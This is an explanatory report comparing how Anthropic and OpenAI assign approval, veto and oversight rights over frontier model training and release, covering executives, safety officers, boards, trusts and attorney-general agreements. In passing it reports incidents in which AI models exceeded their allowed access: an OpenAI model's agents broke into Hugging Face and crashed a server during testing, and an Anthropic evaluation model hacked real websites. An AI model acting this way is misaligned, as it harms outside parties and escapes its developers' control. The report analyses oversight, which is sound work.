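# Who holds approval rights in frontier AI safety policies

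## What it means to hold approval rights over an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them publish rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. A party holds an approval right over such a decision if it requires that party's agreement. Executives, safety officers, directors, trustees, outside reviewers and governments can all have a part in these decisions, but most of them lack approval rights and may only advise, ask questions or learn of the decision afterward.

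Whoever holds approval rights over an AI model can stop its release by refusing to approve it. In 2026, OpenAI faced a decision about whether to release Astra, a model with dangerous capabilities. The company announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety rules. Version 2 of those rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) make a recommendation. The CEO or a person the CEO designates then decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. The CEO can therefore hold a model back, but the SAG cannot, and OpenAI adds that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation.

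A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which capabilities it tests for, what protections it wants at each level of danger, and who decides. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace these frameworks to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic published in September 2023; eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. OpenAI released a beta version of its own framework in December 2023 and used it to create the SAG as an advisory body.

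### Where a decision can stop

A model reaches the public in stages, and someone could halt it at each one. First the developer trains it. Then staff and other software inside the company start to use it, which is called internal deployment. A limited release gives access to chosen customers or testers. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or, if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), to anyone who downloads them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process more coarsely into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The finer division is useful because a company can quickly end a trial with a handful of customers but can never recall published weights.

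An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In mid-2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. A board that could veto only releases would have had no release decision to veto. OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and a score reinforces whatever worked) and putting its largest training run on hold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence about Astra. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this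 documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies share. When a company must decide whether to proceed often depends on how capable the model turns out to be. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the lower danger level, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the higher level, Critical, also needs them during development, so a Critical finding moves the decision from release back to training. OpenAI also treats some changes to an existing model as new deployments, including letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and publishing its weights,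 so one approval does not cover everything the company later does with the model.

### What happens on a no, and on silence

Frontier AI safety policies use their terms loosely. Each term is easier to interpret if one asks what happens when the party given the role says no or doesn't respond.

| Term | If the party says no | If the party says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The decision may not go ahead | The decision waits |
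| Consent | As with approval; the word usually fits a party outside the chain of command, such as a contract partner | The decision waits, unless a rule counts silence after a deadline as a yes |
| Veto | The decision stops | The decision goes ahead |
| Reversal right | The company must undo or halt something already decided | The decision stands |
| Recommendation | The decision-maker may go ahead anyway | The decision-maker may go ahead, unless a rule makes them wait for the advice |
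| Consultation | The decision-maker must hear the objection and may then disregard it | The decision-maker may go ahead once the party has had its chance to speak |
| Notification | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Review | The criticism goes on record; the decision stands unless the reviewer has some further power | The decision goes ahead, unless the company must wait for the finished review |
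| Sign-off | Either as with approval or as with recommendation | Either as with approval or as with recommendation |
| Oversight | Anything from an awkward question to a reversal | The decision normally goes ahead |

A person with either approval or veto rights can block a release by saying no, but the two rights differ when that person doesn't respond. An approver who is ill, overworked or afraid to commit holds up the release, while a veto-holder in the same state lets it through. OpenAI used both defaults in its training guidelines of September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers should examine the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. A manager who doesn't respond therefore doesn't stop it. But the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority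 safety alert within a set time.

Small differences in a policy's wording can change which body holds a power. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, the company chooses outside reviewers for its risk assessments after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside its management. Changes to the policy itself require the board's approval, in consultation with the trust. The trust can therefore block the choice of a reviewer but not a change to the policy. The policy's version history dates the trust's power over reviewers to version 3.2, of 29 April (Anthropic, 2026).

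"Sign-off" can mean approval or little more than a signature. Williams and Freund use the strong sense when they suggest that Anthropic could commit to board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, since the commitment would add little if management could deploy without it. In ordinary office use, though, a team may also sign off its part of a job to say it has no objection, leaving the decision to a manager. Even "approving" can have this weak sense. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes the SAG's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment" to requests for more testing or stronger protections, and leaves the final decision with leadership.

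"Oversight" is an especially ambiguous term because it can describe a body with or without the final say. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group the task of overseeing the framework, although leadership can overrule or bypass the group. It uses the same word for the role of the board, which can reverse decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, material updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", with no mention of a vote. Other companies' documents have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades frameworks clause by clause, quotes one developer's rule that deployment "must be restricted" if the necessary protections are missing. It gives that framework 75% for its go/no-go protocols and 0% for naming the people who own each risk. The developer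 has a governance board that "shall oversee all frontier model operations", but this wording leaves it unclear whether the board can stop one.

### What makes a no binding

In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished duties from powers, which people confuse when they speak of rights. A duty is something a person must or must not do, and a power is the ability to change what others may do. A company that promises to test a model before releasing it takes on a duty. A trust whose approval is required for the release holds a power, because its approval creates a permission that nobody at the company had before. Either can exist without the other. A company may have a duty to consult its board even though the board has no power to stop anything, and a board may have the power to reverse a release but no duty to review it.

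Approval rights need a basis, and the weakest is a company's own policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. An approval right that exists only in such a document lasts until the people who can amend the document remove it. A company that ignores the right will probably face angry staff and bad press before it faces a court.

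A corporate charter, the legal document that establishes the company, is harder to change because amendments usually need a shareholder vote, and decisions that breach it can be challenged in court. Under a contract, the counterparty can sue over a breach and must agree to any change in the terms. OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, are close to contractual commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, counts 20 concessions and considers the most important to be the directors' obligation to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. In Hohfeld's terms, this obligation is a duty. It limits what the directors may consider, but does not by itself give either attorney general the power to approve or block a release.

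A statute binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and the state can punish a breach, but it is less obvious which of the company's documents the statute covers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for further detail on who governs deployment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations. An approval clause in a company's better-known document may therefore have no legal force, or may gain some because the compliance document refers to it, and the wording alone does not settle which.

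Government pressure can stop a model's release without any legal instrument. When an official asks a company to hold a model back, the request is formally a recommendation, and the company is free to refuse. It may still comply because it sells to the government, needs its goodwill, or expects a law otherwise. Since no document defines this power, nobody can say how far it extends or appeal against its use.

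### Formal and real authority

Conversely, a party sometimes holds a valid right while someone else decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent who works for her. They could be a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division manager. The two face at least three possible projects, which look alike until someone investigates. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent independently has probability e of learning the same. The agent makes a proposal and the principal chooses. If she knows the facts, she takes the project she likes best. If only the agent knows them, she accepts his proposal,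 because a project she picked herself could turn out much worse. If neither knows them, they do nothing.

The agent's preference thus prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the principal is uninformed times the chance that the agent is informed. For example, a board might hold the approval right over every decision but learn the facts on its own in only one in ten (E = 0.1), while management knows them in nine in ten (e = 0.9). The board's own judgement then settles 10% of decisions, and management's preference settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither side is informed and no project goes ahead.

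Management's choice prevails in 81% of decisions, but the board will often want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the two sides prefer the same project. If α is 0.8, management gets something the board would not have chosen in 0.81 × 0.2, or about 16%, of decisions.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Each party learns everything or nothing. The agent does not respond to money, so the principal cannot pay him to propose what she wants. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, which is unlikely to hold for a company whose rivals are about to release a model. The agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing, so she accepts it even when she has learned nothing herself.

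That last assumption fits a dangerous model badly, because a catastrophic release is far worse for a board than no release. Aghion and Tirole consider a related case in a footnote, where one of the serious candidate projects would cause the principal a loss and the agent's evidence is "hard", meaning that the principal can verify it at no cost. An uninformed principal then keeps some of her power by refusing until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. A board could use a safety case in this way, provided it can check the contents. If it can't, it must either trust management or refuse without knowing whether the release is safe.

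E and e also depend on each other. The principal investigates more when more is at stake and when she trusts the agent less. When she checks more closely, she overrules the agent more often, and he puts less effort into finding out the facts. He may also prefer that she stay uninformed. In one extension, the agent can give her information at the start that would make her investigation easier. He gains from doing so only if the share of his benefit that he can expect when she gets her way is larger than e. If e is 0.9, that share must exceed 0.9. A well-informed management whose aims differ greatly from the board's therefore has little reason to brief the board early.

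Urgency has the same effect. If every day of investigation means a day of lost profit, and the product will soon be obsolete, the principal looks only briefly before accepting. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually end up rubber-stamping them.

A right to reverse is also weaker because reversing a decision has a cost. In another variant, the agent may start without permission and the principal can stop the project later, at a cost c. She stops it only if she would gain more than c by doing so, which leaves smaller mistakes uncorrected. For an AI model, c depends on the decision point. It is low during a limited trial and higher once customers have built products on the model. Once the weights are public, the company cannot reverse the release.

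Real authority can also favour caution. A safety team may decide most releases without holding any approval right if the chief executive always relies on its evidence. Counting refusals will not show who decides because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, people hold back proposals they know will fail. A board that has never refused a proposal may be a rubber stamp, or it may have deterred people from bringing it bad ones.

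## Who decides on a release inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both let executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI names only the chief executive, who may delegate the decision. The RSO therefore seems to hold an approval right that OpenAI's safety advisers lack, though it applies most clearly to a periodic report and only loosely to any particular release.

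### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

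The directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only when the case for release relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the danger. They receive the internal criticism with the report, so they can see the experts' objections even if these did not persuade the executives. At least 200 employees also get the final report without redactions. None of these readers can stop a release by objecting, but their number makes it hard for the executives to hide a serious objection.

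Anthropic's policy gives the approval to "the CEO and RSO", which most naturally means that both must agree. Anthropic could easily have written that the CEO decides after consulting the RSO. But the policy has no procedure for disagreements between the two. Nobody has a casting vote, the question does not automatically go to the board, and no clause requires a release to wait until they agree.

Refusing to approve a Risk Report would also stop very little by itself. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and each one covers models that were already in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the RSO withheld approval, those models would stay online and Anthropic would eventually miss its publication deadline. The refusal would affect only the "downstream" plans, and the policy does not tie specific releases to specific reports.

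### What governs a single release at Anthropic

Under its policy, Anthropic will not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and behaviour, adds that these analyses "generally" go through the same internal process as Risk Reports, so the CEO and the RSO should usually approve them. "Generally" allows exceptions, however, and Anthropic can change the wording in its next system card without amending its policy.

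For smaller steps, the closest thing to a clause requiring approval of each release is in the RSO's job description, which includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". This implies a power to refuse, since the RSO's approval would add nothing if it had to be given. It does not establish that a decision must wait for the RSO, or what happens if the company makes one without asking.

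Anthropic also does not define "relevant". That may help the RSO, who also makes judgement calls about how to interpret and apply the policy. Depending on how assertive they are, an RSO could claim a say over every launch or leave most of them to the product teams. The RSO only "reviews" major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A limited release to partner companies could therefore involve approval of the deployment but only a review of the contract that makes it possible.

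Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in early 2026 shows how far a real decision can differ from these clauses. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for behaviour its developers did not intend, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and wider internal use began on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Further testing showed that the model could, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic then offered it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, and published the system card on 7 April.

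The company notes in a footnote that its policy did not require it to hold the model back from general release. The policy's risk thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, Zvi finds it odd that cyber risks are still not among the core threats. If the RSO approves deployments based on the policy's risk assessments, it is unclear whether the RSO has any formal say over a release whose main danger is hacking. In its overview of the Mythos Preview decision, Anthropic writes that "we decided", which doesn't show whether the RSO approved the plan or only heard about it.

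A release can also consist of several decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company released one set of weights as two products on 1 September. Anyone may use Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. Anthropic chose to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, but set its other cyber filters cautiously enough that they also block some harmless requests. Outside testers had an advisory role, and their findings contributed to what the company calls its "launch decision-making". Any of these choices could change the risk, and it is hard to say which count as "relevant" deployment decisions.

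Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 between Risk Reports. According to Zvi, the August report covered events up to 15 July, about seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic used the system card to update the assessment. The executives' approval of the August report may have set the baseline for the launch, but it can't have covered the final model's test results.

Some models are never released to the public, so the main decision about them is whether to deploy them internally. In *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was internally using a model it called Model 2 and had no current plans to release it. Zvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models,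 so its executives had weaker evidence for their decisions about Model 2. The company acknowledged that this made it less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports.

Most of the policy's rules for internally deployed models apply after staff have begun to use them. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Only the RSO's duty to approve clearly applies before deployment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", which suggests that the 24-hour check has become more regular.

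### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of leaders from different parts of the company and advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a designate. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, last updated on 15 April 2025, OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair.

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches one of the danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff have to make the case that the safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more restricted release. Leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the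 decision.

OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so the group cannot hold up a release by continuing to ask for tests. Anthropic has no such rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so an undecided RSO can probably delay a decision that needs their approval.

The SAG does hold one approval right, at an earlier stage. It reviews and approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets its danger levels to match the threat models, and these levels determine which releases need special safeguards. The SAG could therefore affect many later launches by insisting on a demanding threat model for cyberattacks, even though it can't stop any of them. It is less clear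 whether leadership could also bypass the SAG at this stage.

The framework limits what the CEO may decide. It requires safeguards at the High and Critical levels, and it commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has determined what safeguards would be adequate. But the CEO also judges whether the company has met these conditions. If the SAG thinks the safeguards are too weak and the CEO thinks they are sufficient, the release goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

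OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would let any one of several senior managers veto a training run, but not a release. The company has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face break-in, and the role of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may change.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who is informed | Must two people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | Internal experts draft it; staff and usually outsiders comment | CEO and RSO | Board and trust, promptly after approval; at least 200 staff see the full report | Apparently yes, with no rule for a split |
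| Anthropic: analysis of a significantly more capable model released between reports (RSP 3.4; system card, April 2026) | Generally as for a Risk Report | Generally the CEO and RSO | The public, through the published analysis; generally also the board and trust | Generally yes |
| Anthropic: other "relevant" development and deployment decisions (RSP 3.4) | Not specified | The RSO must approve; the policy names no other decision-maker | Not specified, though the next Risk Report discusses some internal deployments | Unclear |
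| OpenAI: deployment under the Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | SAG | CEO or the CEO's designate | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the decision | No |

Neither company's arrangement is necessarily the industry norm, because Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have their own policies and may divide power quite differently.

### One accountable executive or two approvers

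Speed is the most obvious reason to let one executive decide. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software to help them defend their systems. If a second approver had delayed the release by a month, those organisations would have had a month less to find and fix flaws. A second approver could also delay an update that strengthens a model's safeguards, since it may need approval like any other deployment.

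A company needs speed most when it has to withdraw a dangerous model. A policy can require two people to approve a release without slowing a withdrawal, as long as either of them can halt the release alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice, but a deadline would also prevent such delays. The company could, for example, give a second approver two weeks and send the decision to the board if they did not answer.

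A single decision-maker also makes responsibility clear. If a release goes wrong at OpenAI, the CEO can't say that the SAG approved it, because the SAG only gives advice. With two approvers, the CEO may trust that the safety officer has checked the details, while the safety officer assumes that the CEO has weighed the larger risks. Responsibility may be even less clear at xAI, where, according to Zvi, Elon Musk has said there is no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. If this is accurate, it is hard to tell whose refusal would block a release. Anthropic's arrangement has much less of this problem because it names both approvers, but each would be easier to hold to account if they had to give separate written reasons.

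The main argument for a second approver is that a chief executive has a commercial interest in approving releases. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, now has to satisfy public shareholders while applying the company's safety policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its lead, for its mission.

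On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Ortutay described this as a delay to the model's training, whereas *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described it as a delay to the release. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

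The delay is good evidence that a chief executive will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but much weaker evidence that a second approver is unnecessary. Amodei chose to wait, and since April the policy has stated expressly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, as Anthropic explained when it published version 3.1. Requiring a second approval would not have removed that freedom, because it makes a model harder to release but no harder to hold back. A second approver matters when the CEO wants to go ahead and the safety officer does not. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and a policy that relies on one executive depends on that person's willingness alone.

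A second approver adds more protection when their judgement is more independent of the first approver's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company considers 100 unsafe releases and the CEO would mistakenly approve 20 of them. A second approver who is just as good, and makes mistakes independently, would catch 80% of those 20 and let 4 through. But if the CEO approved 15 of the 20 because the company's tests missed the danger, a second approver who relies on the same tests would miss those 15 too, catch 4 of the other 5, and let 16 through. Requiring a second approval also blocks more safe releases. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of safe releases, independently of the other, the share refused rises from 10% to 19%.

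Companies miss some things that no approver could have known about. Zvi reports that in one Anthropic evaluation, the AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after the events at OpenAI led it to review its past evaluations. If the CEO and the RSO had both approved a report before then, neither could have taken these incidents into account. A second approver therefore helps more with conflicts of interest than with ignorance, and helps most when both people know about a danger but only one is under pressure to play it down.

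### Can the RSO refuse the CEO?

If the RSO is a member of staff, they presumably work, directly or indirectly, for the CEO. Williams and Freund trace the commitment to appoint an RSO to the first version of Anthropic's policy, and the company expanded the RSO's duties in October 2024. According to AI Productivity, a technology website, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role. The article is undated and seems to describe the policy as it stood around October 2024, so somebody else may hold the post now.

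"Member of staff" is misleading if the RSO is a co-founder, who is hard to dismiss and can probably argue with the CEO as an equal. But a co-founder is also likely to own a large stake in the company and to share the CEO's commercial interest in a release. A salaried safety specialist would have less money at stake but would be easier to replace. The policy allows either appointment, and neither makes the approver independent of both the CEO and the value of the company's shares.

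On paper, the RSO can refuse to approve a Risk Report, and very likely an individual deployment too. The CEO could then argue that the decision isn't "relevant" and so doesn't need the RSO's approval, but the RSO interprets the policy. The CEO could also seek to amend the policy, but the CEO and RSO must propose amendments together, and the board must approve them. Replacing the RSO looks easier than either, and an RSO who expects to lose the job after a refusal may never refuse. It looks easier because Anthropic promises in the policy to maintain the position but doesn't state who appoints the RSO, who may remove them, or whether the board must be told first.

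The RSO has some protection. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report possible breaches of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not the company has substantiated them. If the CEO went ahead without a required approval, the RSO could report this as a breach, and the directors should hear of it within about three months, which might be long after the release. They would hear promptly only if the company had investigated, substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. A refusal to approve is not itself a report of a breach, so an RSO who wanted the promised protection would be wise to file a report as well.

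The reporting rules cover misconduct by the RSO more carefully than misconduct by the CEO. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the CEO. Staff can take complaints to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, but that executive may well report to the CEO. Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting and retaliation, and announced in March 2026 that it had expanded the available channels.

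An RSO's best protection may be the embarrassment a refusal would cause. After approving a Risk Report, the CEO and the RSO must send it to the board and the trust. A CEO who acted alone would have to send them a decision with only one of its two approvals, and hundreds of employees would have read the report behind it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep former employees from raising safety concerns in public, so an RSO who lost the job over a refusal could say so, within the limits of confidentiality. These pressures would be much weaker in a less dramatic case, such as when the RSO has doubts, the launch date is close and nobody wants to trouble the board.

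OpenAI's SAG can embarrass a CEO too, since the Safety and Security Committee may ask why leadership rejected its advice. But OpenAI's rules allow the CEO to overrule the SAG. An Anthropic CEO who overruled the RSO on a Risk Report would probably be breaking the company's rules, which gives Anthropic's directors firmer grounds to intervene. Those grounds would be stronger still if the board alone could remove an RSO, or if a release had to wait until the board had heard the RSO's objection.

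## What boards and trusts can approve, reverse or only review

Directors can often order the company to withdraw a model after executives have approved its release, but how much this helps depends on when the directors find out. If a release needs the board's approval, management has a reason to send the directors the evidence quickly, because the model can't be released until they have read it. If the board can only reverse a release, management gains from telling the directors late, because the model stays online in the meantime.

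Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed model will do $10 million of harm a week for ten weeks unless the company withdraws it. Withdrawal costs $5 million on the first day, plus $5 million for each week customers have spent building products on the model. A board that hears on the first day can prevent $100 million of harm for $5 million. After six weeks, withdrawal would prevent $40 million of harm for $35 million, and after seven it would prevent $30 million for $40 million. A board that weighs the costs at seven weeks would leave the model online, even though it would not have approved the release.

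Directors also can't hear about a problem before the staff recognise it. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of OpenAI describes the weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by the agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. As of September, the public did not know whether the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had heard about any of the earlier incidents. If it hadn't, its power to intervene was useless during those weeks.

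### What OpenAI's safety committee can halt

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility" into safety processes. The committee may review decisions and demand reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, while the board may reverse decisions.

Six months later, OpenAI agreed to give the committee more power so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, authorizes the SSC to require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

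The memorandum also requires the company and its controlling nonprofit to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be the stronger of the two powers, because a release has to wait until the SSC approves it.

The scope of the approval right is unclear. "Effective" suggests that the company needs the committee's agreement in practice, whatever form the agreement takes. The memorandum calls the right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but doesn't describe that practice. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The wording of the power to halt mentions only releases, but the approval right refers back to the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment", so it may also cover training and internal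 use.

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also asked many times for more information "prior to final review", and some of these requests delayed releases too. He reported no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is decent evidence that the SSC can delay a release in practice, even though a "request" sounds like something the company could turn down. If a release slips because the committee hasn't finished its review, the company is waiting for the committee, as it would under an approval right. The testimony is weaker evidence about what would happen in a serious dispute, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the CEO minded.

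### Who sits on the committee and who can enforce its powers

The memorandum makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit's board and keeps its chair, Kolter, off the company's board. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly get and anything else they get about AI safety and security. The memorandum names no other members. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, the others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

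As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Every other SSC member at that time was therefore also a director of the company whose releases the committee reviews.

By law, a person who sits on both boards should reach the same decision on safety and security issues in either seat. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on those issues, and the nonprofit's directors must serve the same mission. But these directors also oversee the company's growth, and it would be very hard to prove in court that one of them had considered revenue when voting on a release. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The overlap between the boards also weakens the nonprofit's power to remove the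 company's directors, because most of the people voting on the removals would be voting on themselves.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards. California's terms gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, to stay off the company's board. OpenAI had not named the second director by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. California does not require the second director to join the SSC, so OpenAI could comply while Kolter remained the only SSC member without a seat on the company's board.

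The California memorandum is an agreement between the state's attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The SSC's powers are therefore much harder to remove than anything in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite on its own. However, OpenAI's employees and users are not parties to the memorandum, and neither is the SSC. If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit could sue under its contract with the company. But nearly all the directors who would have to authorise the lawsuit also sit on the company's board, which makes the attorney general a more likely enforcer.

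The attorney general would first have to learn of a breach. OpenAI must hand over the SSC's contract and give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report each objection the SSC raises to a release.

The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general an approval right either. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a cut in its own power to appoint directors. During the notice period, the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and, if it objects, go to court.

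Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, though two requested delays are few for a committee that reviews one of the world's busiest AI developers.

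### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing board members. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic amended its charter to create a class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial interest in the company, and elect their own successors.

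The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages, and by October 2026 it could fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three sitting directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

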